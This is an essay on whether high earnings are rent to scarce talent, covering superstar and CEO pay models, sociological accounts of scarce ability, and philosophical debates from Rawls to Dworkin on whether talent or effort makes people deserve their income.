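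Training complicates the calculation further. Ricardo noticed that a farmer pays more for a farm with drains, fences and good buildings, and argued that the extra payment is a return on the money spent on those improvements, not rent. The lawyer who earns $180,000 more than it takes to keep her in the job might never have spent seven years studying if the job had paid only $120,000. Part of the $180,000 is therefore a return on her training, and only the rest comes from being able to do something that few others could learn.

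### One performer and a whole market

In *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), the American economist Sherwin Rosen based a theory of very high pay on the fact that some workers can serve ever more customers. The theory requires two conditions. Quantity must be a poor substitute for quality, as hearing ten mediocre singers doesn't make up for missing a great one. The performer must also be able to reach more people at little extra cost, as a singer can by making a recording.

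Suppose listeners would pay $20 to hear the best singer in the country and $19 to hear the runner-up. If both perform only in concert halls and can each fill 100,000 seats a year, the best singer earns $2 million and the runner-up $1.9 million, so the gap in pay is about the same as the gap in quality.

Suppose both singers make recordings, which cost almost nothing to copy, and 50 million people each want one. The runner-up cuts her price to attract buyers, but even if she gives her recording away, the best singer can charge just under $1 and keep every listener, because people value the best singer's recording at $1 more. The best singer earns nearly $50 million and the runner-up earns nothing. As with Ricardo's land, the best singer's income depends on the gap between her and the next best, but here that gap is multiplied by the number of people she can reach. Listeners gain too, since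 they now pay about $1 for something they value at $20, so an enormous income isn't evidence of overcharging.

Real listeners have varied tastes, so the second-best performer would still have some customers. In Rosen's model, many sellers survive, but earnings rise faster and faster with quality. The size of the market matters most. The singer Elizabeth Billington was said to have earned £10,000 in a season around 1800. Alfred Marshall, an English economist writing before radio, doubted that any singer would earn much more, because a human voice can reach only so many people. Recording and broadcasting removed that limit.

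Economists disagree about whether stars have to be better than their rivals. *Stardom and Talent* (Adler, 2005) contrasts Rosen's view that they do with Adler's own theory, in which people enjoy an artist more when they know the work and can discuss it with friends. They therefore gain by following whoever already has followers, and a small early lead can make a star of one among several equally able artists. The experiment with separate music "worlds" fits this theory well, at least for songs of middling quality. William Hamlen tested Rosen's idea on 115 singers who recorded in the United States between 1955 and 1987, using a measure of the richness of their voices. Singers with better voices sold more records, but sales rose less than in proportion to quality. This is limited evidence against Rosen, because a rich voice is only part of what makes a good record.

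In *A Competitive Model of (Super)Stars*, Perri (2012) argues that a few sellers can also take a large share of earnings in markets that don't meet Rosen's conditions, and that small differences in quality may not produce large differences in pay in those markets. A very high income alone is therefore not enough to tell whether the earner is slightly better than the next person, much better or just luckier.

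In many jobs, rare ability adds little to total output. Stinchcombe (1963), in *Some Empirical Consequences of the Davis-Moore Theory of Stratification*, compared the actor Alec Guinness with a housepainter. An actor three times as good as the alternative might double the value of a film, because he makes the plot, the sets and the other actors worth more. A painter three times as good as his colleagues adds about 3% to the output of a crew of 100.

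### Chief executives

Nobody can copy a chief executive like a recording, but her decisions affect the whole firm, so the same small advantage in ability is worth more in a bigger firm. A company also has only one such job to fill. Autor (2026) explains in the lecture slides *Superstars & Mediocrities* that employers can't combine several ordinary workers into one "super-worker", and that pay in such jobs need not be proportional to skill.

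*Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (Gabaix and Landier, 2008) models how firms compete for chief executives. A chief executive's ability raises her firm's value by some percentage. That percentage is worth the most dollars to the largest firm, so it outbids the others for the best person, the second-largest firm gets the second best, and so on. Each firm stops bidding when a slightly better candidate would cost as much extra as she would add to the firm's value. This gives w′(n) = C × S(n) × T′(n), where n is the rank of the firm and its chief executive, w is pay, S is the firm's value, T is ability and C is the strength of ability's effect on value. The mark ′ means the change from one rank to the next. A chief executive's pay is what the lowest-ranked one earns plus the increase at each rank up to her own.

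Gabaix and Landier applied the model to American figures for 2004, when the 250th-largest firm was worth $25 billion and median pay among the 500 best-paid chief executives was $8.34 million. They estimated that having the country's best chief executive for a year, at no extra cost, would raise the 250th firm's value by only 0.016%. Yet the best chief executive earns about 530% more than the 250th.

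Both figures follow from their formulas. The gain is ½ × (1 − 250^(−2/3)) × $8.34 million ÷ $25 billion, or 0.016% of the firm's value, which is about $4 million. The ratio of pay is the cube root of 250, or 6.3, so the best chief executive would earn roughly $52 million. The 250th firm would lose money by paying an extra $44 million for a gain of $4 million. A firm worth $500 billion would gain about $81 million from the same improvement, so it could afford to hire her.

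The 530% figure is less reliable than it looks because it is based on the assumption that firm sizes follow an exact pattern, with the largest firm 250 times the size of the 250th. Under that pattern, the largest American firm of 2004 would have been worth more than $6 trillion, several times what any American firm was actually worth that year.

Gabaix and Landier inferred the 0.016% from pay, assuming that firms compete for managers and don't overpay them, rather than measuring anyone's ability. Their simplest argument is that if hiring someone for an extra $25 million would raise a $25 billion firm's value by more than 0.1%, the firm would already have hired him. This holds only if boards bargain hard on behalf of shareholders; otherwise, we can infer little about ability from pay. The calculation shows that tiny differences in ability would be enough to justify the pay, but not that boards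 are paying for those differences.

The model does better on changes over time, at least recently. Between 1980 and 2003, American chief executives' pay and the value of large firms both rose about sixfold. *CEO Pay and Firm Size*, by Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat, later checked the years after the original data ended. Between 2007 and 2009, firm value fell by 17% and pay by 28%. Over the next two years, firm value rose by 19% and pay by 22%. But the simple model can't explain why pay in the United States hardly changed from 1936 to 1970. Japanese firms also became far more valuable in the 1980s without a similar rise in their bosses' pay.

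The main rival explanation is the "skimming" view of Lucian Bebchuk and Jesse Fried, who argue that chief executives influence the boards that set their pay and take as much as they can without causing outrage. Gabaix and Landier reply that, taken literally, this would mean the average American chief executive steals about 80% of her pay, which they find implausible. Yet overpayment can spread in their own model. If 10% of firms decide to pay twice as much as firms of similar size, the others have to raise their offers to keep their managers, and everyone's pay doubles. If 10% of firms decide to pay half as much, pay falls by only 9%. Gabaix and Landier accept that growth in firms' earnings might explain half of the rise in pay since 1980 and spreading overpayment the other half.

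Some evidence on boards favours a mixed account of this kind. In 2001 Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan found that the pay of oil company bosses rose with the world oil price, which no boss controls. Company size alone could explain that, because a higher price makes an oil company more valuable. But across American companies they found less of this pay for luck where a large shareholder sat on the board, and company size doesn't explain why an attentive owner would matter.

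### Three explanations of why ability is scarce

Rosen's theory and the model of chief executives assume that few people are good enough for the top jobs. Sociologists and lawyers have asked why there are so few, and their answers imply different things about how much of high pay is rent.

The American sociologists Kingsley Davis and Wilbert Moore argued in 1945 that some positions matter more to a society than others and need special skills. Few people have the talent for these positions, and training takes years of sacrifice, so they said the positions must offer more money, comfort or prestige to get able people to prepare for them. They thought most people were clever enough to become doctors, for example, but that hardly anyone would endure the training without a large reward. They called inequality an "unconsciously evolved device" for filling the most important jobs with the best-qualified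 people. If they are right, much of a surgeon's high pay isn't rent, because she would not have become a surgeon without it.

Melvin Tumin's critique (1953), which shares the main title *Some Principles of Stratification* with their article, attacked nearly every step of their argument. He saw no neutral way to rank jobs by importance, since a factory needs its unskilled workers, as a group, as much as its engineers. He also doubted that training is much of a sacrifice. Parents usually pay for it, often out of the high earnings from their own positions, and students have more freedom and prestige than people their age who work in shops and offices. Tumin guessed that professionals earn back the wages they lost during training within ten years of starting work, then go on earning more for decades. His guess leaves out interest, so the true period would be longer, but it seems very unlikely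 to last a whole career.

Tumin's best objection is that inequality hides talent. Where schooling depends on parents' money, many poor children never find out what they could do. People who reach the top also tend to restrict entry, as he thought American doctors had done. If he was right, doctors are scarce partly because other doctors limit their numbers, and their pay includes rent. His suggestion that satisfaction in the work or a sense of duty could replace high pay is weaker, because it rests on the claim that nobody has proved it impossible.

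Davis replied that he and Moore had tried to explain inequality, not justify it. He added that their theory was an abstract one about all societies and couldn't be used directly to describe the United States. His reply answers the charge of bias but not the point about doctors. Stinchcombe later offered a more modest reading of the theory, in which a society may fill most positions by birth as long as it recruits for the important ones more by talent.

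Jonathan Mijs, in *Earning Rent with Your Talent* (2020), goes much further than Tumin. He compares talent today with land under feudalism, as an inherited source of income that few people question. He counts as talent both what people are born with and the manners, ambition and ease with teachers that parents pass on. He argues that talent pays only if somebody in authority recognises it, and his main evidence is the sociologist Jerome Karabel's study of admissions at Harvard, Yale and Princeton. Karabel found records in which officials discussed how to keep out groups they didn't want. They added "character" to the criteria, then letters of recommendation and interviews, and they gave weight to athletic ability because they believed Jewish applicants were poor athletes. Mijs places this after the Second World War, but the best-known part of Karabel's account took place in the 1920s, when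 Jewish students were doing well in the entrance examinations.

Mijs's remaining argument is that professions protect the positions in which talent earns money. Lawyers and doctors limit their numbers through examinations, and many countries require people to hire a notary to buy a house or accept an inheritance. This surely raises pay, but probably not by enough to explain why the lawyer in the office earns ten times as much as the cleaner. The economists Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger estimated that American workers in jobs that require a licence earn about 18% more than similar workers without one.

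Mijs also counts sport as a case of manufactured rent. Nobody could earn money from basketball skill before the game was invented in 1891, and a star can now earn $45 million a season. But inventing a popular game is different from limiting the number of people who may play it. Mijs says that rent comes from artificial limits on supply, whereas in Ricardo's example fertile land is naturally scarce. The distinction matters because abolishing a licence can remove an artificial scarcity but not a natural one.

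In *The Meritocracy Trap* (2019), Markovits agrees with Mijs that the American elite passes its position on to its children, but he thinks the children really are more skilled. He estimates that if a rich family instead invested the extra money it spends on a child's education, the child would inherit about $10 million. Much of the child's later salary is then a return on money that the parents put in, like the payment for Ricardo's drains.

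Markovits adds that a supply of elite workers creates demand for their skills, as in home lending. Banks once employed many mid-skilled loan officers to judge whether each borrower could repay. Now clerks collect standard information, and a small number of very highly trained finance workers turn thousands of loans into securities and price them. On his account, firms developed these methods because there were enough highly trained people to run them. The new methods then raised those people's pay and eliminated the mid-skilled jobs, which gave rich parents a reason to spend even more on schooling.

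### Evidence that would separate them

The three accounts lead to different expectations about what would happen if something changed.

| If this happened | Davis and Moore would expect | Mijs would expect | Markovits would expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pay in all top jobs fell by a third** | Fewer able people train for them | Almost everyone stays, and others still want to enter | People already trained stay, but parents spend less on training |
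| **Licences and elite admissions became less restrictive** | Little change in pay | Pay falls and the work is as good as before | Rich children still win most places, because they have more skill |
| **Many more people had elite training** | Pay falls | Pay falls, unless the profession finds a new way to limit entry | Pay may fall at first, then rises as firms invent ways to use them |

In 2013 Henrik Kleven, Camille Landais and Emmanuel Saez found that star footballers tend to move to European countries with lower top tax rates. A single country therefore can't treat their pay as pure rent, but this is little evidence of whether they would give up football if every country taxed them heavily. To test Davis and Moore's claim, a study would need a pay cut that reached a whole occupation.

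Stinchcombe proposed testing Davis and Moore's theory on jobs whose importance changes. Generals matter more in wartime, so their rewards should rise relative to other elites', and more of them should be promoted for ability instead of length of service. As European kings lost political power, succession should have become more strictly hereditary, with fewer disputes over it and fewer attempts to remove bad kings. He also expected pay to be more unequal where one person's ability multiplies the value of everyone else's work. He reported no results, and the last test wouldn't distinguish Davis and Moore's theory from Rosen's, which would predict the same inequality.

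College admissions are a better test of Mijs's claim about gatekeepers. In 2023 Raj Chetty, David Deming and John Friedman compared applicants to twelve of the most selective private colleges in the United States. Children from the richest 1% of families were more than twice as likely to attend one as middle-class children with the same test scores. Much of the gap came from preferences for the children of former students, the recruitment of athletes and high ratings for non-academic qualities. None of these advantages was associated with greater success after college, but high test scores were. So Mijs is right that these colleges reward traits that rich children tend to have and that predict little about later success. Markovits can point out that rich parents also pay to raise their children's test scores, which do predict success.

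Finance is a harder case for Markovits, although he takes examples from it. If banks pay more because their staff have become more skilled, staff ability should have risen with salaries. In Sweden it did not, according to the conscription scores that Böhm, Metzger and Strömberg used. But those scores measure general ability at about eighteen, so they would miss skills people acquired later at an expensive university.

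Markovits's claim about technology is the hardest to test, because the supply of skill and the technology that uses it grow together. The economist Daron Acemoglu made a similar argument in 1998. The number of American graduates rose quickly in the 1970s, and their pay advantage over other workers shrank. In the 1980s the advantage grew rapidly, as expected if firms had by then designed new equipment for all those graduates. Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz explain the same years without any such effect. They argue that demand for educated workers grew fairly steadily for most of the twentieth century, and that graduates' advantage rose after 1980 mainly because the number of new graduates grew more slowly. Training many more people would lower the pay of the highly skilled if Goldin and Katz are right, but could eventually raise it if Markovits is.

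## Whether talent or effort makes people deserve their income

Scarcity explains how the lawyer can earn ten times as much as the cleaner, but not whether she deserves to. She might claim to deserve it for her talent, her hard work, what she contributes or having won a fair competition. Rawls denied that talent or hard work could support that claim, and most later writers on desert have had to answer him.

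### Rawls's argument

In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) considers an economy in which anyone may apply for any job and the market sets incomes. People's shares then depend on the talents they were born with, on whether anyone developed those talents, and on accidents, and he calls all of these influences morally arbitrary. Many people would like to remove the influence of family and schooling but keep that of talent, a position Rawls thinks is unstable. Someone who objects that a rich child has better prospects than an equally gifted poor one should, on reflection, also object to a gifted child's advantage over less gifted children, because nobody earns either advantage.

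His case against desert has four steps. He doesn't state the third, but the argument needs it.

1. Nobody deserves the talents they were born with, just as nobody deserves to be born into a rich family.
2. The character that makes people work at their talents depends in good part on a fortunate upbringing, for which they can take no credit.
3. People can't deserve an advantage that comes from something they don't deserve to have.
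4. So neither talent nor effort gives anyone a claim to an economic system that pays them more.

The philosopher Chris Bertram points out in *Rawls against desert* (2004) that Rawls was discussing how to choose the rules of a whole economy, not who should get more once the rules exist. Rawls agrees that if a firm promises a bonus to whoever sells the most, the best salesman is entitled to it. But the salesman can't demand that society adopt rules under which selling pays well. The political theorist Jacob Levy replied in the comments that many careful readers have found a broader claim in Rawls's 1971 book, that nobody really deserves anything.

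Hardly anyone disputes that talents are undeserved. Rawls later called this a truism, and asked whether people really think they deserved to be born more gifted than others. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick (1974) argues that people are entitled to their talents even if they don't deserve them. A lawyer with a good memory didn't take it from anyone else, so in Nozick's view she may keep it and whatever she fairly earns by using it.

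Nozick does object to what Rawls says about character. Rawls lists talent, upbringing and accident as the causes of people's incomes, but leaves out what people choose to do with their talents. Nozick argues that Rawls can leave this out only by attributing everything notable about a person to outside causes, which is risky for a philosopher who wants to defend human dignity. Evidence from twins and families supports only the weaker claim that willingness to work is partly inherited and partly formed at home. Rawls claims no more than that when he writes "in good part". But if upbringing explains only part of a person's effort, she may deserve credit for the rest. Rawls ignored the rest for a practical reason. Gifted people are more likely to try hard, and he saw no way to correct for their good fortune.

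Rawls's view of character also raises a problem about punishment. If a lucky upbringing weakens a claim to reward, an unlucky one should weaken the case that a thief deserves prison. He calls it misleading to treat just pay and just punishment as mirror images, because criminal law exists to enforce duties that people have under any economic system. The American philosopher Michael Sandel objected in 1982 that Rawls can't consistently hold people responsible for a bad character but not for a good one.

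In his best-known reply, Nozick rejects the unstated third step, denying that the foundations of desert must themselves be deserved "all the way down". A painter can earn the right to keep her painting without having earned her eye for colour, and Nozick adds that Rawls can earn praise for writing *A Theory of Justice*. In 1977 Alan Zaitchik showed that if the step were true, nobody could ever deserve anything. If a woman deserves thanks for pulling a child from a river only if she deserves her strength, then she must also deserve whatever made her strong, and so on back to events before her birth, which she cannot have deserved. Anyone who thinks the rescuer deserves thanks must therefore reject the step.

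In 1979 another American philosopher, George Sher, considered a narrower principle that avoids this result, on which an undeserved advantage matters only when one person has it and another lacks it. Nobody deserves to have air to breathe, but this doesn't undermine anyone's achievements, because everybody has it. On this principle, the lawyer may deserve thanks for a well-drafted contract, but she doesn't deserve more than the cleaner if the difference comes from a talent the cleaner was born without. Nozick's reply therefore defeats the sweeping version of the third step but not the comparative version, which is the one that matters for unequal pay.

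Even if the lawyer doesn't deserve her higher pay, it doesn't follow that she should have less. Nozick looks for a principle that would justify this step and finds none that Rawls could use. One candidate is that people should have only what they deserve, but Rawls rejects distributing income by moral desert. Another is that undeserved differences should have no effect on pay, but Rawls's difference principle allows inequalities that benefit the worst-off, so some people would still earn more because of their talents. The last is that shares should be equal unless there is a moral reason for inequality. Nozick asks why equality should be the starting point, since someone who goes to one cinema instead of the one next door doesn't have to justify treating the owners differently.

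Nozick is right that a premise is missing, but Rawls says his remarks about desert are not, strictly speaking, his argument for the difference principle. That argument concerns the rules people would agree to if they didn't know their own talents. The remarks answer the objection that the talented already have a moral right to more, and they do so fairly well if the comparative principle holds.

### Effort

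Rawls thought that paying people for conscientious effort came closest to the ordinary idea of rewarding the deserving. Effort also seems to be more under people's control than talent. Sher added that people who find it harder to try can often make up for it. For example, an easily distracted student can work in a library. If so, people who try less aren't always less capable of trying.

Effort is hard to measure in a way that would justify anyone's pay. The lawyer and the cleaner both work fifty hours a week, so if hours are the measure, they deserve the same. If the measure is how unpleasant the work is, the cleaner may deserve more, but only she knows how much she dislikes it, and she would have a reason to exaggerate. Roemer's method of ranking people against others from the same background partly answers Rawls, because it corrects for the average effect of a lucky upbringing. But it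 doesn't correct for differences between children from the same background, some of whom may have been born with more energy.

Paying for effort also has strange results. Suppose two translators translate the same contract equally well. Ana enjoys the work and finishes in four hours, while Ben hates it and takes ten. If they deserve pay in proportion to their hours, Ben should get two and a half times as much as Ana, and she could earn more by working slowly. A third translator who spends ten hours on a text that nobody wanted should get as much as Ben. Few people would accept this rule, even if they admire Ben for persevering.

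A more modest principle is that people deserve compensation for the burdens of their work, including long training, danger and bad hours. This would justify some of the lawyer's higher pay, since she spent seven years studying. It would also justify higher pay for a cleaner who starts at four in the morning, and under this principle the gap between them would probably be much smaller than it is now.

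### Contribution

Contribution is easier to observe than effort, because customers can judge a contract without knowing how hard it was to write. The British political theorist David Miller argues that in working life, where people cooperate for practical purposes, they deserve rewards in proportion to their contributions. He thinks need should govern families and close communities, and equality should govern relations between citizens. Under Aristotle's rule of proportional shares, if one of three people has contributed twice as much as each of the others, 100 units are divided into shares of 50, 25 and 25.

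Miller also answers the objection that contributions depend on luck, by distinguishing luck in a performance from luck in the circumstances that made it possible. If a gust of wind carries a bad archer's arrow to the bull's-eye, she doesn't deserve the prize. A good archer who was lucky to grow up near an archery club does deserve it, because the shot was still hers. This distinction fits how people judge competitions, but it doesn't meet the comparative principle, since someone equally promising may have grown up without a club nearby.

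The harder problem is defining a contribution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several measures. One is the most that buyers would pay for a product. By that standard a diamond ring is a larger contribution than a jug of water, which seems wrong to many people. Another is how much buyers gain from the sale, meaning the difference between the most they would have paid and what they did pay. Mankiw's measure is marginal product, the output that would be lost without that person's work.

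Marginal products don't add up to what people produce together. The encyclopedia's example is a worker who makes 100 widgets a day in a factory. Neither the worker nor the factory would make anything without the other, so each has a marginal product of 100 widgets, although there are only 100 to share. In the case of the two recording singers, the marginal products add up to too little. Each of 50 million listeners values the best singer's recording at $20 and the runner-up's at $19. If the best singer vanished, listeners would lose $50 million in value, which is about what she earns. If only the runner-up vanished, they would lose nothing. If both vanished and nobody could replace them, listeners would lose $1 billion, so $950 million of the value the singers offer between them is in neither one's marginal product.

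The best singer's contribution on this measure also depends on who else can sing. If an equally good singer started recording tomorrow, the first one's marginal product would fall to zero, though she would sound the same. Rawls found it absurd that a person's moral worth should vary with the number of people who offer similar skills. Someone who ties desert to contribution can reply that moral worth is separate. A person who brings water to a desert does more good than one who brings it to a lakeside village, without being a better person. That reply is sensible, but it means that what people deserve on this view depends partly on where they are and who else is there. Mankiw can accept that, but most people who speak of deserving a salary mean something that depends more on the earner.

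### Merit after a fair start

Mulligan tries to avoid these problems by arguing that people deserve income for their contributions only if opportunities were equal. He infers that societies must make opportunities equal, since people ought to get what they deserve.

Mulligan agrees with Rawls that luck undermines desert, but denies that natural talent is luck. In his interview with 3:16, he imagines that Ann is more talented than Nancy because Ann's rich parents paid for lessons, and he agrees that this weakens Ann's claim. But he thinks her inborn traits don't weaken it, because she couldn't have existed without them. He draws on the American philosopher Saul Kripke, who argued that a person could not have come from a different egg and sperm. Ann didn't exist before she had her genes, so she couldn't have been lucky to get them. Mulligan concludes that if opportunity were equal, the remaining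 differences in income would come from natural traits and choices, and people would fully deserve them.

This is the most direct answer to Rawls's first step, but it would also apply to a child born with a painful genetic disease, who couldn't have come from a different egg and sperm either. Nearly everyone would call the disease bad luck. Brute luck is also defined as fortune that doesn't result from a gamble someone chose, and Ann didn't choose her genes. Finally, Kripke's claim covers only a person's origins, not every trait that develops from them. The same egg and sperm could have produced a duller Ann if she had been malnourished as a child.

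Families make a fair start hard to achieve. Some parents teach their children to love music, others encourage sport, and some show little interest at all. The American political theorist James Fishkin argued in 1983 that a society can't fully combine three things that most people want: giving jobs to the best qualified, giving children from every background equal prospects, and leaving parents free to raise their children. If people can deserve their income only when opportunity is equal, nobody in any existing society deserves theirs. Mulligan sometimes describes an unequal start as weakening a person's claim to their income instead of cancelling it. This is easier to believe, but he would then need to explain how much of the lawyer's pay she doesn't deserve because she went to a good school.

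In *Desert* (1987), Sher defends merit without assuming a perfectly fair start. He argues that an employer who chooses the best-qualified applicant treats all the applicants, including those who fail, as people whose deliberate acts can make a difference, while an employer who picks a cousin ignores what the others have made of themselves. This is a good reason to hire the better lawyer, but it doesn't show how much the firm should pay her. Mulligan does reach conclusions about pay, and favours a high top tax rate, perhaps 90% on the part of any income above $4 million.

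### Why markets may ignore desert

Some of the strongest defenders of free markets agree that high earners may not deserve their pay. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), the Austrian-born economist Friedrich Hayek distinguished merit, meaning praiseworthy effort, from the value of the result to other people. Suppose one chemist finds a useful drug by accident in a month, and another finds an equally useful one after ten miserable years. The second has more merit, but patients gain no more from her drug. Hayek wanted people to be as useful as possible with as little pain and sacrifice as possible, and paying people for sacrifice would encourage the opposite.

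He also thought that nobody could know enough to reward merit. An authority would have to judge how hard each person had tried, with what motives and against what obstacles, and then adjust everyone's income to match. People would need to please the judges instead of deciding for themselves what to do. The encyclopedia, following David Schmidtz and Peter Boettke, answers that this is an objection to central planning, not to merit as an ideal. Markets might recognise merit better than planners do, which would be a reason to prefer markets.

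Nozick's reason doesn't depend on markets having good effects. He asks readers to imagine that income is distributed in whatever way they think just, and that a million basketball fans then each pay an extra 25 cents to watch the star Wilt Chamberlain, who ends the season with an extra $250,000. Everybody started with a just share and the fans gave the money willingly, so Nozick sees no injustice in the result. The fans paid because they enjoyed watching Chamberlain, not because they judged that he deserved the money. A government would have to interfere continually with what people do with their own money to keep incomes in line with desert or any other pattern.

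The Canadian philosopher G. A. Cohen replied in 1977 that the fans' consent doesn't show that the result is fair to everyone else. Children who never bought a ticket will grow up in a society where Chamberlain's family has more money and perhaps more power. The example also assumes that people owned their shares outright before the season began, with no tax due on later gains, which an egalitarian would dispute.

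Bertram agrees with Hayek and Rawls that free markets don't pay people what they morally deserve, and he contrasts the investor Warren Buffett with the firefighters of September 11, 2001. Levy adds in the comments that Nozick agreed. Another commenter replies that markets reward talent and effort on average, and that the unfairness comes from chance. The evidence on earnings only partly supports this reply, because ability raises expected pay, but pay also depends on family, year of graduation and how many other people have the same skill.

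Hayek saw a problem with no longer telling people that they deserve what they earn. In 1976 he wrote that young people may need to believe they will succeed if they try, although some of the worthy will inevitably fail and some of the unworthy will succeed. He worried that many defenders of the market relied on that belief, and that people who later found it false would turn against the market.

### People who try and fail

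The belief that success comes from effort can also hurt people who fail. The American psychiatrist Scott Alexander described its effect on him in "The Parable of the Talents" (2015). At school he won prizes in English without studying and got a perfect score on the verbal part of the SAT, the American college entrance test. In calculus he worked extremely hard and barely passed with a C-minus. His parents and teachers held him up as an example in English and told him he wasn't living up to his potential in mathematics. He found both judgements unjust, because he felt he had done nothing to earn the prizes and had worked so hard for the C-minus that, he joked, the school should have put up a statue to him.

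Alexander thinks people deserve credit for trying, which is why he wants the statue. He was hurt by the belief that results show how hard someone has tried. A teacher who holds both beliefs will take a C-minus as proof of laziness and blame the student, while a teacher who believes only that effort deserves credit would have to find out how hard the student had worked.

Alexander's younger brother joined his beginners' piano class at about the age of four, soon became its best student and later made a career in music. As far as Alexander remembers, his brother didn't practise much harder at first. But people praised his brother's playing, which made practising more enjoyable, while Alexander got polite encouragement and gave up. By adulthood his brother had worked harder at music, but much of that effort was a result of his early success, so hours of practice are a poor measure of what each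 brother deserved.

Alexander also compares intelligence with depression and obesity. Many people consider it kind to say that these conditions are largely biological, because it spares the sufferer blame. With intelligence, they tend to think it kind to say the opposite, and tell a struggling student that anyone can do well by working. Alexander asks what this implies for people who will never do well, such as some of his patients, who can't subtract seven from a hundred. He also discusses the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who grew up in poverty and taught himself from borrowed books. If inborn ability played no part, Alexander argues, anyone could tell a beggar that he might have done what Ramanujan did.

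One man's memories can't show how much of his trouble with calculus was inborn. He may have had bad teachers, though he wouldn't be to blame for that either. Encouraging people to believe in effort also does some good. In 2019 David Yeager and colleagues reported an experiment with about 12,000 American students in their first year of high school. An online lesson of less than an hour, teaching that people can develop their intellectual abilities, raised the grades of lower-achieving students by about 0.1 points on a four-point scale. That is a real gain from a cheap lesson, but most of the differences between students remain.

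### Equal standing and humiliation

Alexander's advice is to stop tying people's worth to their intelligence. The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson had made a related case about politics in "What Is the Point of Equality?" (1999). She criticised luck egalitarians, who think that inequality is unjust when it comes from brute luck, and imagined the letters that a "State Equality Board" would send with its compensation cheques. In one, the board tells the untalented that other people place little value on what they have to offer, so the state will make up the difference. She argues that a government can't pay people for being inferior without insulting them, and that it can't easily decide who deserves help without prying into how responsibly everyone has lived.

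Anderson thinks governments should ask whether people can live as equals, without anyone dominating or looking down on them. People need enough income, education and health to take part in work and politics, and they shouldn't have to prove that they deserve it. Anderson also doubts that anyone's contribution is separate from other people's. The basketball star Michael Jordan couldn't score so many points if nobody swept the court, and a lawyer can see clients in a clean office because somebody else cleaned it. This is a good reason not to treat the cleaner as a burden on more productive people. It is less help in deciding whether the lawyer should earn twice or ten times as much as the cleaner, and Anderson worries less about income gaps once everyone has enough to live as an equal.

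In *The Tyranny of Merit* (2020), Sandel argues that believing people deserve their success or failure does harm whether or not the competition is fair. Successful people come to think that their success is their own doing and that they owe little to those who have done less well. People who fail hear that they could have made it if they had tried, so they feel humiliated as well as poor. He thinks the resentment this causes, especially among people without degrees, helped populist politicians in 2016. His worry is close to Young's, but Sandel is describing actual voters. He offers more argument than measurement. Wages and many other things also changed for workers without degrees over the same decades, so it is hard to tell how much of their anger came from humiliation.

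Sandel blames meritocracy for credentialism, the habit of treating a degree from a famous college as a requirement for good jobs and a sign of worth. Mulligan also criticizes credentialism, but he sees it as a departure from merit. He thinks a Harvard education is not much better than one at the University of Massachusetts, yet brings far larger rewards. In his view, employers who prefer a weaker candidate from Harvard are ignoring merit, and they should instead judge applicants on what they can do.

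Chetty, Deming and Friedman's study of twelve selective American colleges partly supports Mulligan. They estimated that attending one of these colleges instead of a leading public university raised a student's chance of reaching the top 1% of earners by about half, and roughly tripled the chance of working at a prestigious firm. But it made little difference to average earnings, so the advantage is mostly access to a small number of elite jobs. The study can't show whether students got those jobs because of the college's name or what they learned there.

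Even if Mulligan is right about credentials, he has answered only part of Sandel's complaint. Better tests of ability would help excellent graduates of ordinary universities, but they would also take away the excuses of people who did badly. Today a rejected applicant can tell himself that the firm cared too much about Harvard. Mulligan expects pay gaps to be much smaller in a true meritocracy, so losing would cost less money, but people could still look down on the losers. Sandel proposes that elite colleges reject applicants who couldn't do the work and choose among the rest by lottery, so that the students who get in know they were lucky. Mulligan could not accept this, because a lottery would ignore differences in merit among the qualified applicants.

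## The egalitarian case for making talent less scarce, and replies to it

Sandel and Mulligan disagree about how colleges should pick students, but under either plan a graduate's pay would still depend partly on how few other people could do her job. Some egalitarians would like to reduce that scarcity, and AI has made this a realistic prospect for lawyers, programmers and other well-paid professionals. The egalitarians' argument has five premises.

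1. Much high pay is a rent to ability.
2. Ability depends heavily on talent, and talent is brute luck.
3. Inequality that comes from brute luck is unfair.
4. Rents can fall without any loss of work that people need, because a rent is by definition more than it takes to get the work done.
5. A technology that lets many people do what only a few could do before lowers these rents.

If all five premises are true, such a technology makes society fairer. The premise that inequality from brute luck is unfair comes from the luck egalitarians, whom Anderson criticized through invented letters from a State Equality Board. Most writing on talent and rent predates modern AI and was usually written with taxes in mind.

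### Nagel and Dworkin on talent

In an essay reprinted in *Mortal Questions* (1979), the American philosopher Thomas Nagel wrote that after reducing racial and sexual injustice, societies would still face "the great injustice of the smart and the dumb", who get very different rewards for similar effort. He blamed the market, where pay depends on demand and many of the traits most in demand come largely from talent. He wished for a practical way to separate professional posts from the esteem and money that go with them, without hospitals having to hire worse surgeons. A reviewer for the libertarian magazine Reason (1981) called this "dumb stuff". AI might bring about part of what Nagel wanted by reducing the demand for certain talents, though he was not thinking of machines.

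Nagel's remark leaves open how much the less talented should get. In 1981 the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed a way to work it out. He imagined shipwrecked people who divide up an island by auction. Everybody bids with the same number of clamshells, and the auction continues until nobody would rather have someone else's bundle of goods. Then people start working, and the better farmers get richer. Dworkin thought a farmer should keep what she earns by choosing to work longer, but not what she earns by being more talented. To decide how much the others should receive, he asked what insurance everyone would have bought against having talents that earn little.

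The thought experiment works only if people don't know what their talents will earn. *Sovereign Virtue*, a First Things review of Dworkin's book of that name, explains that if people knew, future low earners would buy a lot of insurance and future high earners would buy none, so the premiums could never cover the payments.

Suppose 100 people face the same odds. One will be able to earn $1 million a year, 79 will be able to earn $50,000, and 20 only $10,000. Guaranteeing everyone $30,000 means giving each of the 20 low earners $20,000, which costs the other 80 people $5,000 each. Most people would buy that policy. A policy that pooled all their earnings would give everyone the average, $51,500. The 79 people in the middle would gain only $1,500 from it, but the top earner would owe the pool nearly $950,000 a year and would have to keep doing her best-paid job to pay it, even if she would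 rather teach. Philosophers call this the slavery of the talented. Dworkin thought sensible people would avoid this risk by insuring for a modest income. He never named a sum, but he was sure it would be well above what American welfare programmes provide.

Governments would collect the premiums as taxes and pay out the benefits. Pomona College (2023), in philosophy course notes, raises two objections. Nobody bought the insurance, so it is odd to treat people as if they had chosen their level of cover. The average policy might also pay too little for someone with great needs. Dworkin can answer the first fairly well, because he uses the imagined purchase to estimate what people would think reasonable if they all faced the same risk, not to claim that they agreed to anything. The second is harder to answer, since the payment depends on what the average person would buy.

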